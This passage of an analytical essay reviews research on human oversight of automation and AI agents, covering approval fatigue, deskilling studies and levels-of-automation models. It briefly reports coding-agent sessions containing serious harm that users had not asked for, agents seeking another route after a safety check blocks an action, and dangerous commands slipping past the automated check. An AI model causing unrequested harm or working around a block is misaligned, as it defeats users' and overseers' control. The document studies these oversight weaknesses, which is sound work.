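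The experiments support Green on several points. Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention achieved nothing, and it is not obvious that a legal duty to stay alert would achieve more. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could inspect, test and change the code, yet most of the silent defects remained in the work they handed in. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse every dangerous command but rarely did.

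Effective oversight may still be possible despite these results. Most of the successful fixes in *Looks Fine to Me* came from people who tested a specific risk, and the success rate nearly doubled after one round of feedback. Practice and suspicion may each account for some of that gain, as one participant began to think "there might be a trap in the questions". But feedback helped Mackworth's observers too. A company that wanted to meet the purpose of Article 14 could measure how many planted errors its overseers catch, which would be better evidence than a record of their approvals.

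### Tests, friction and selective review

One reply to Green is to ask people for fewer, more carefully chosen judgements. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission requests, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan is easier to understand than a line of commands, comes up less often and concerns something the user cares about. Many of these rejections probably happen because users change their minds, not because they catch a mistake, so the figure shows that people engage with plans but not that they judge them well.

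Anthropic has made its automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. Safe actions go ahead. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do it or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those using the check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. However, users chose which mode to use, and may have used them for different kinds of work.

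Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that this check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In principle, people should review requests better when they see fewer of them, because a larger share will deserve a refusal. Anthropic did not report whether they do.

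Automatic tests have a similar limit. They catch only what somebody thought to test for, but a pass can also reassure people about what the tests didn't cover. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an agent's interface could state what a passed check establishes and highlight untested requirements. They did not try this, but it addresses the point where most of their participants went wrong.

Friction means making people think before they can approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce people's reliance on wrong advice from AI. Users may dislike it, though, and half of Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid permission requests, so friction probably has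 to be rare or people will bypass it.

Employers can also monitor the reviewers. If review times keep falling while approvals stay constant, people may have stopped reading. The results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that time is a reasonable signal, but reviewers who know they are being timed can just leave the window open longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that collecting such data is workplace surveillance that managers could use against people.

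Other remedies on their list, such as breaks, rotating people between tasks, and giving the review to somebody who gains nothing from approving the work, take more of the human time that automation was supposed to save. Uber adopted remedies of this kind after the Tempe crash. It put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds and reports them to their supervisor.

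## What happens to skill when a machine does the work

A rested, alert and suspicious reviewer can still miss an error because they have lost the knowledge needed to recognise it or never had it. Bainbridge expected operators who stop controlling their plant by hand to lose such knowledge. People use the word "deskilling" for three different effects, which need different evidence.

An expert's skill may fade through disuse. To show this, researchers would have to test the same experts without the machine, both before they start relying on it and again later, and compare them with similar experts who kept working by hand.

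A learner who relies on the machine may never acquire the skill. This effect is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the machine, then test everyone without it.

A profession may stop producing experts even if its present members keep their skills. To show this, researchers would have to follow several intakes of recruits for as long as it takes to become an expert. AI assistants came into wide use in late 2022, so for most professions not enough time has passed.

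### Airline pilots without their computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had once trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised even occasionally with all the automation off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon.

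The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, apart from what Casner and colleagues call "rustiness". Without autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities while arriving at the airport. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work. In one test they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and automatically switches to each new leg of the route. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no significant errors.

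Pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures, then made instruments go wrong. The pilots almost always noticed something odd. But when an altimeter lagged, five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 followed the false speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of them set off this warning four or more times.

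Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the decay from the pilots' earlier training. In a 1971 experiment they cite, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, then tested them after training and again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills survived well, but cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether rather than supervising an autopilot, but the pattern is the same. Bainbridge had worried particularly about the physical sense of how strongly to act and when, which seems to last better than she feared.

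Automation may not have to cause this decay. During the simulator flights, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they spend the free time thinking about something else. Some pilots may also be less attentive than others, whatever equipment they fly.

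### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report from France's air accident investigator, the BEA (2012), the pilots had taken over from the autopilot less than four and a half minutes earlier.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. The aircraft would have stayed practically level if nobody had moved its nose up or down. The co-pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose, which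 pilots learn in their first few hours of training. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning, and the one flying kept pulling back on the stick.

This resembles the airspeed failure in Casner's simulator. The BEA's analysis points at least as much to skills that the pilots had never acquired as to skill decay. The co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for another type of Airbus. Those sessions took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and the trainees knew the warning was coming. Airline pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude at all, and the BEA found that training did not fill the gap. It also wrote that training limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills, so it did not rule out decay.

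The aircraft made the diagnosis harder. The display that shows the pilot which control inputs to make disappeared and came back, at times with a command to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, so correctly lowering the nose could set it off again. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. A well-practised crew might have recovered anyway, but one accident can't show how much of the failure came from lost skill.

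### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared experts before and after they began working with AI. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics used it only on some days. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

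The researchers looked at the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Period | AI | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about one patient in 17 these doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

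However, this was an observational study with no comparison clinics, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor took to withdraw the instrument, which is when doctors do most of their looking. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were being examined. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

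Even when using the AI, doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. Lost skill would explain the drop only if the AI didn't make up for the loss, whereas a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without the AI.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report another objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate. A better reason for doubt is that the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

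Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. That would be a loss of effort, which might return within days. A trial that timed the doctors and tested them again after a few weeks without AI could distinguish lost effort from lost skill.

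Accountants provide a clearer case of forgetting. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes 2018 research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, on a group of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several routine parts of their job.

### Developers learning a new library

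The evidence about learners is better because researchers have run randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a set of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked.

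Afterwards they took a quiz without AI. The assistant group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent), a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations. That group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but this could easily be chance. The biggest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into a median of three errors during the task, compared with one for those who had it, and had to fix the errors themselves. Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so.

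Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
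| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, which averaged around 65 per cent. Those who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored much the same as those who pasted it. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions about concepts might have scored well with any method.

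The quiz also came right after about half an hour of work, so it is weak evidence about skill built up over months. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, since using an agent requires even less from the user. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Students who learned more with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a larger trial, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, and got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI and the others banned it. Students then took a test without help, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without help.

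Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

The two trials gave participants different goals. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to work as quickly as possible, whereas the students were there to learn and had the same amount of time with or without AI. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. The tests also measured different things. A chatbot can explain gene editing, but programmers probably learn to find errors mainly through practice.

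*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, since generative AI became available, students working unsupervised have spent less time on the kinds of maths problems it can solve, and they remember less of the material in supervised tests. This evidence is observational, but it comes from outside the laboratory, where students can stop when the assignment is done. Contractor and Reyes excluded that possibility by fixing the time.

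Contractor and Reyes also sorted AI users by their chat logs. They classed 61 per cent as "augmentation" users, who mostly asked for explanations, and 9 per cent as "automation" users, who had the AI write for them. Most of the rest did both. The automation users handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. All the students had the same chatbot, so the two terms here describe students' habits rather than the machine. The automation group probably had fewer than ten members, and they too had chosen their approach.

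Designers can make the more useful habit the default. In a trial in Turkish secondary schools, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave hints written by teachers. Pupils who had practised maths with the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it, and the hints largely prevented this. But preventing that harm does not show that a chatbot teaches more than a textbook would. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted practice problems. How much the students retained depended on how the researchers organised their later practice with AI.

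### Junior work and future experts

The argument about professions has four steps:

1. People become experts partly by doing simple tasks under somebody who corrects them.
2. AI can do many of these tasks more cheaply than a beginner.
3. Employers therefore give beginners fewer such tasks, or hire fewer beginners.
4. Years later there are too few experts, including people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

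No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because a firm that pays to train people may lose them to one that doesn't.

The Trio experiment supports the idea that people learn by struggling with fairly simple tasks. Contractor and Reyes also cite Autor and colleagues' 2026 study of patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers' unaided work later improved, but junior lawyers' did not. If this holds elsewhere, working with AI may teach more to people who already know enough to learn from its drafts than to those who most need to learn.

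The later steps are mostly inference. Hiring of young workers is a separate question, but Margondai and colleagues find that the expected shift of human work towards judging and checking is "barely visible" in labour-market data. Nobody has yet tracked recruits who trained with AI up to the point when they should have become experts. Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that future programmers "may not understand the foundations of coding that well at all", and he expects the same in accounting and law. The accountants he studied can't confirm this forecast, because they had learned their skills and then forgotten them.

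The argument also assumes that people build skill through the tasks AI takes over. This is probably true of some tasks, but a junior lawyer who spends a year formatting citations may learn very little about law. Employers could replace lost experience with deliberate training, as airlines do with simulators, although the Air France crew's simulator sessions had not prepared them for a stall at high altitude.

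### Which losses matter

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few adults can do long division quickly, for example, and this rarely causes trouble. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. They hypothesize that AI could have a different effect, because people using a calculator still decide what to calculate, whereas AI can take over the reasoning too.

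Losing a skill matters if people must still take over from the machine or judge its work. An engineer whose calculator breaks can get another one, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft by hand. Airlines could reasonably let pilots forget how to tune a radio beacon if no aircraft needed one. Pilots would still need to know where the aircraft is, to notice when the computer is taking it the wrong way.

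Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the concepts, and deliberately left out code writing. The group that used an AI assistant did worse on the quiz, which covered skills that a supervisor of AI needs. People can spot some errors in work they could not do themselves, but this result makes it hard to dismiss the loss as similar to forgetting long division.

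A defender of augmentation could object that these researchers tested people without their tools, whereas Engelbart defined capability as belonging to a person and their tools together. By that standard, a developer who has forgotten a great deal may still be more capable than before. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9 per cent described using AI for work that had previously been beyond them. These self-reports don't show whether the developers could have caught a mistake in that work. Still, the objection is good where the tool will always be available and somebody else can check the result.

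For other work, Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skills that oversight depends on. They recommend regular practice without AI, but this may be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings.

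## Levels and stages of automation

Designers usually have to decide which parts of the work to automate and how far to automate them. Human factors researchers have been trying since 1951 to give them a method for deciding.

### Fitts's list

The first well-known attempt came from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) planned research for a US board developing a new system for guiding aircraft. They first had to guess what people would still do in it, so they listed what people and the machines of the time each did better.

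| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
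| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do, and that some of their statements were "little better than informed opinions". For example, they suspected that people might cope with overload better than machines. Their evidence was that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed observers thought human operators would have put some calls through.

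They also anticipated much of Bainbridge's argument. They thought people were poor monitors, so they suggested that machines should monitor people. Equipment could, for instance, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They thought people's tasks should keep them active and be interesting in themselves.

Designers still couldn't use the list to decide what to build. It goes out of date as machines improve, and AI systems now do much of what is in the left-hand column. It also compares people and machines on one ability at a time, but an operator who gives up one function may get worse at the others. Finally, it doesn't cover cases where a computer proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it.

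Designers also lacked the measurements they needed to use such a list properly. Fitts and colleagues had asked for research to establish standards of human performance, but in a 1985 review Price found that the necessary data did not exist and thought they probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning quoted this review in their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, and thought Price had been right so far.

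### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles whose operators control sensors and mechanical arms remotely. Sheridan and Verplank described a ten-level scale of how much of this control an operator leaves to a computer. The table paraphrases the simplified version that later researchers mostly use.

| Level | What the computer does | Does it need consent to act? |
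|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | It doesn't act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It doesn't act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It doesn't act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | It doesn't act |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Yes |
| **6** | **Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts** | **No: this is the first level where it can act without consent** |
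| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | No |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | No |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | No |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a great deal when the operator is distracted. If the operator doesn't respond, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 onwards, the operator can't prevent an action and can only find out about it afterwards.

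The scale covers choosing and acting, but not the work that comes before a choice. A machine that sorts alarms by urgency and leaves the operator to deal with them automates part of the work, yet it would still be at level 1.

### Four stages, each with its own level

To fill this gap, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided work into four stages, based on a simple account of how people process information:

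- Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. At a low level of automation, a machine moves a sensor to scan an area. At a higher level, it highlights what seems important, and at a very high level it hides the rest.
- Information analysis is working out what the data mean. A simple aid extends a trend into the future, while a more advanced one combines many readings into a single assessment.
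- Decision selection is choosing what to do. The ten levels apply most directly to this stage.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples the pages automates more of this stage than one that only prints them.

The level of automation can differ from stage to stage, so a system needs four ratings, one for each stage. For example, in one hospital a computer might diagnose patients while doctors decide on and carry out the treatment. In another, doctors might make the diagnosis while a computer chooses the drug and controls the pump that delivers it.

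### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model as a procedure for designers. The designer first chooses a stage to automate and a provisional level for it, then asks how this would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. For example, if trials show that people and machine together perform better as the level of decision automation rises from 1 to 4, and worse once it passes 6, the designer can work within the range of 4 to 6.

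Within that range, the choice depends on how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. The designer repeats the process for the other stages and may have to return to the first, because a change at one stage can affect what the operator knows or has time to do at another.

Parasuraman and colleagues define risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. A computer that makes a £10,000 mistake in one decision out of ten therefore carries the same risk, £1,000 per decision, as one that makes a £1 million mistake in one out of a thousand. But an operator will probably stay alert to the first computer because it is often wrong, and may well have become complacent and stopped checking the second long before it makes a mistake.

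For high-risk decisions where a person may have to take over, they argue that the computer should do no more than recommend an option (level 4). They allow higher levels where an error would do little harm and, like Bainbridge, accept full automation where a person could not react in time.

If designers automate a risky decision anyway, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that they leave part of the action to a person. The operator then has to do something deliberate to carry out the decision, which gives them a last chance to review it. They lose that chance if both the decision and the action are highly automated.

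They illustrate this with recommendations for future air traffic control:

| Stage | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High, if the system proves reliable |
| Information analysis | High, if the system proves reliable |
| Decision selection, low risk | High |
| Decision selection, otherwise | No higher than 4 |
| Action implementation | High for low-risk decisions, but moderate if the computer makes risky ones |

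If two aircraft are on course to come too close, the computer can detect the conflict, predict when it will happen and suggest that one of them climb. The controller then decides whether that aircraft should climb.

### The model applied to billing code

The programmer who has to make a company charge new customers by the day can use a code-completion tool, a chat assistant or a coding agent. These are approximate profiles of the three:

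| Stage | Code completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant code and rules | Low: reads the code nearby | Low: the programmer pastes in what seems relevant | High: searches the program and chooses what to open |
| Working out what they mean | Low: shows no analysis | High: explains the code and what a change would affect | High: also runs tests and interprets failures |
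| Deciding what to change | Level 5, for a line or a few lines at a time | Levels 2 to 4, depending on the question | Levels 5 to 7, depending on its settings |
| Making the change | Low: inserts the text the programmer accepts | None: the programmer copies the code across | High: edits files and runs commands |

The ratings depend on the product, since some chat assistants can search files, and on its settings. An agent that asks before every command works at level 5, while one that finishes the job and then reports what it did works at level 7.

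The completion tool gets a higher decision level than the chat assistant because it inserts its own suggestion when the programmer presses a key. The ten levels record whether the computer needs approval but not how much each approval covers, so accepting a line of code and accepting an agent's changes to forty files can both count as level 5.

The stages are also harder to separate in an agent than in a radar system, because an agent goes through all four many times and chooses what to read next. If it never opens the file that contains the refund rule, it has failed at the first stage. A programmer who reviews only the finished change may not notice, because nothing in the change shows that the agent skipped the file.

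To apply the model to the billing change, suppose the programmer first considers letting the agent work at level 7. This would take the least effort. But the programmer might not learn how the new rule treats refunds, would be tempted to check less after a run of good changes, and would get little practice reading billing code. These are reasons to try a lower level.

The consequences of errors also matter. A mistake in charging could affect every new customer for weeks before anybody complains, so the rule for risky decisions applies. The agent could search and analyse freely, preferably listing what it had read. It would then recommend how to charge for the day a customer joins, and the programmer would decide. The agent could name variables by itself, and it could edit and test a copy of the program without asking because mistakes there are easy to undo.

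A person would then have to take a deliberate step to put the change into the live system. Clicking "approve" would technically meet this requirement, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A better final check would probably be to work out by hand what a customer who joins on the 31st should pay and compare that with the program's answer.

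### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

The main evidence on how the choice of stage and level affects people is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The psychologist Linda Onnasch led the analysis, and Wickens and colleagues based the lumberjack effect on it.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch's team counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, or the same level at a later stage. They could not rank two systems if one did more at an early stage and the other did more at a late one, as with the code-completion tool and the chat assistant. The agent ranks above both, because it does at least as much at every stage and more at some.

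For each experiment, the team used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. Tau runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
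| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the clearest result. The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the loss of situation awareness narrowly met it. In two experiments, workload rose as automation increased.

The drawbacks seemed to grow most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The second correlation is strong, but only two of the six experiments appear to have tested how people coped by hand after a breakdown.

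Onnasch's team found no safe middle level of automation with the benefits but not the drawbacks. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over manually is a serious concern. Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed a similar rule in 2000.

One of the 18 experiments compares the stages more directly. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that gave instructions for dealing with it, and others had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with a wrong display did worse than those with none. Their performance dropped more when the wrong display was the one that gave instructions.

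In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept control of firing the weapon than when the computer also fired it. This also supports leaving the last step to a person, although responding faster to the monitoring task doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions about when to fire.

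### The critics' evidence from real workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, contributed a result on how people performed by hand after a failure, and it found no effect of more automation.

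*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), a study of nuclear control-room crews, found that situation awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues object to its measure of situation awareness, which asked operators to judge which readings were important but not what the readings were, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

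Railway signalling offers some support for high automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* compared three arrangements, in which the signaller set every route, trains followed paths laid down in advance, or a computer set routes from the timetable. Workload fell as automation increased, even when the service was disrupted, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level. This result does not contradict the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation rather than disruptions to the train service.

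Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to consider abandoning levels of automation altogether, a view they reached after a long series of simulator studies. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list work at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway going back to 1997, under the subtitle "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".

They also point out that people who tried to use levels in practice have given them up. Several airlines introduced policies with a fixed hierarchy of levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that don't form a simple order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

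The airlines' experience is a good argument against rating a whole cockpit on one scale, but a weaker one against a model that rates four stages separately. The shortage of experiments with professionals is a more serious problem. The results from pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study give some support to the distinction between information and decisions, but a few studies aren't enough to determine whether level 4 or level 5 is better for a particular power station. The procedure is more useful for identifying questions to test than for answering them.

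### Changing the level during the work

A designer who picks a level in advance has to guess how busy and how alert the operator will be. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's harms to designers who fix its type and level this way. Adaptive automation instead changes the division of work during the task.

In adaptive automation, the system can change the level of automation in response to the operator's performance, physical signs such as heart rate or brain activity, or an event such as an engine fault. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews the development of adaptive automation, along with attempts to classify an operator's state from measurements. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change the level.

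Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the idea in 1996. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while a computer monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the computer failed. After 40 minutes, they were missing most of its failures. One group then took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes before handing it back to the computer. In a second group, only people who had been performing badly did so. Both groups later caught significantly more of the computer's failures than people for whom the computer had monitored the engines throughout.

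Encouragingly, a short period of manual work made people better supervisors afterwards. The difficulty for designers is that an overloaded operator needs the computer to take work away, while a complacent one may need it to give work back. Both may miss the same signals, so a system could mistake one condition for the other and make things worse.

Frequent changes can also confuse people about who is doing what. Claude Code has a simple form of adaptive automation, in which the user goes back to approving actions by hand after an automated check blocks several of them. Users then take over just after something unusual has happened, when they may not have been following closely. In the 1996 experiment, people took over while the automation was working normally, which is a much easier time to catch up.

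### New scales for AI agents

The rise of AI agents has led to another set of scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines six levels by the AI's role, starting with no AI at level 0.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | "Levels of AGI": the AI's role |
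|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and decides, with help on request | Tool: automates routine parts of a task the person controls |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and work, and can take over | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads | Collaborator: works with the person as an equal |
| 4 | Approver: helps when the agent is stuck and signs off important actions | Expert: leads, while the person guides it or does smaller tasks |
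| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent and switch it off | Agent: works fully autonomously |

The word "consultant" refers to the AI in "Levels of AGI" but to the person on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent consults the person. Anyone who uses the word to describe a product therefore has to specify whether the AI or the person gives the advice.

The scales also differ on what determines the level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, explains that Morris and colleagues expect higher autonomy to become possible as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. They imagine asking the same agent, with the same tools, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3 it asks the user what the report should be like. At level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5 it writes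 the report without asking.

Feng and colleagues place "copilot" products, which help while the user works, at level 1, and the coding agent Devin at level 4. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work that involves many low-stakes decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues give similar advice, but their four-stage model allows a different division of work on the billing change. At Feng's level 1, the user does most of the planning and looks up most of the information, while under the four-stage model, an agent can do nearly all the searching and analysis and leave the risky decision to the programmer.

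The newer scales cover things that the old ones missed, including agents that plan over long periods. Feng and colleagues also allow for the user to be another AI system, and their levels specify how a user can intervene, such as by editing the agent's work directly at level 2 or sending it comments at level 3.

They drop the separation of stages and, with it, the designer's routine check on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Feng and colleagues do discuss the benefits of low autonomy for learning, but they leave open the question of how to stop approvals becoming "meaningless rubber stamping". They also have no equivalent of levels 7 to 9 on the old scale, which differ only in whether the computer tells the person what it has done.

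Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. To find that level, a tester would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add more help in each round until the agent succeeded often enough. This test doesn't quite measure autonomy as they define it, because they wanted to keep autonomy separate from ability. An agent designed to work alone would receive a low level if it often failed.

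Organisations are using the scale to manage risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. It cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation. Jamieson and Skraaning criticise the driving levels for excluding automatic emergency braking even though it controls the car's motion.

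A level can also be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval to do so, though the first may look more dangerous. On their scale, a coding agent whose user approves every request is still at level 4.

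## Whether more automation means less human control

Both the ten levels of automation and the newer scales for AI agents run from human control at one end to machine control at the other. On these scales, more automation always means less human control. If that is also true in practice, a company that wants its staff to stay in control has to automate less.

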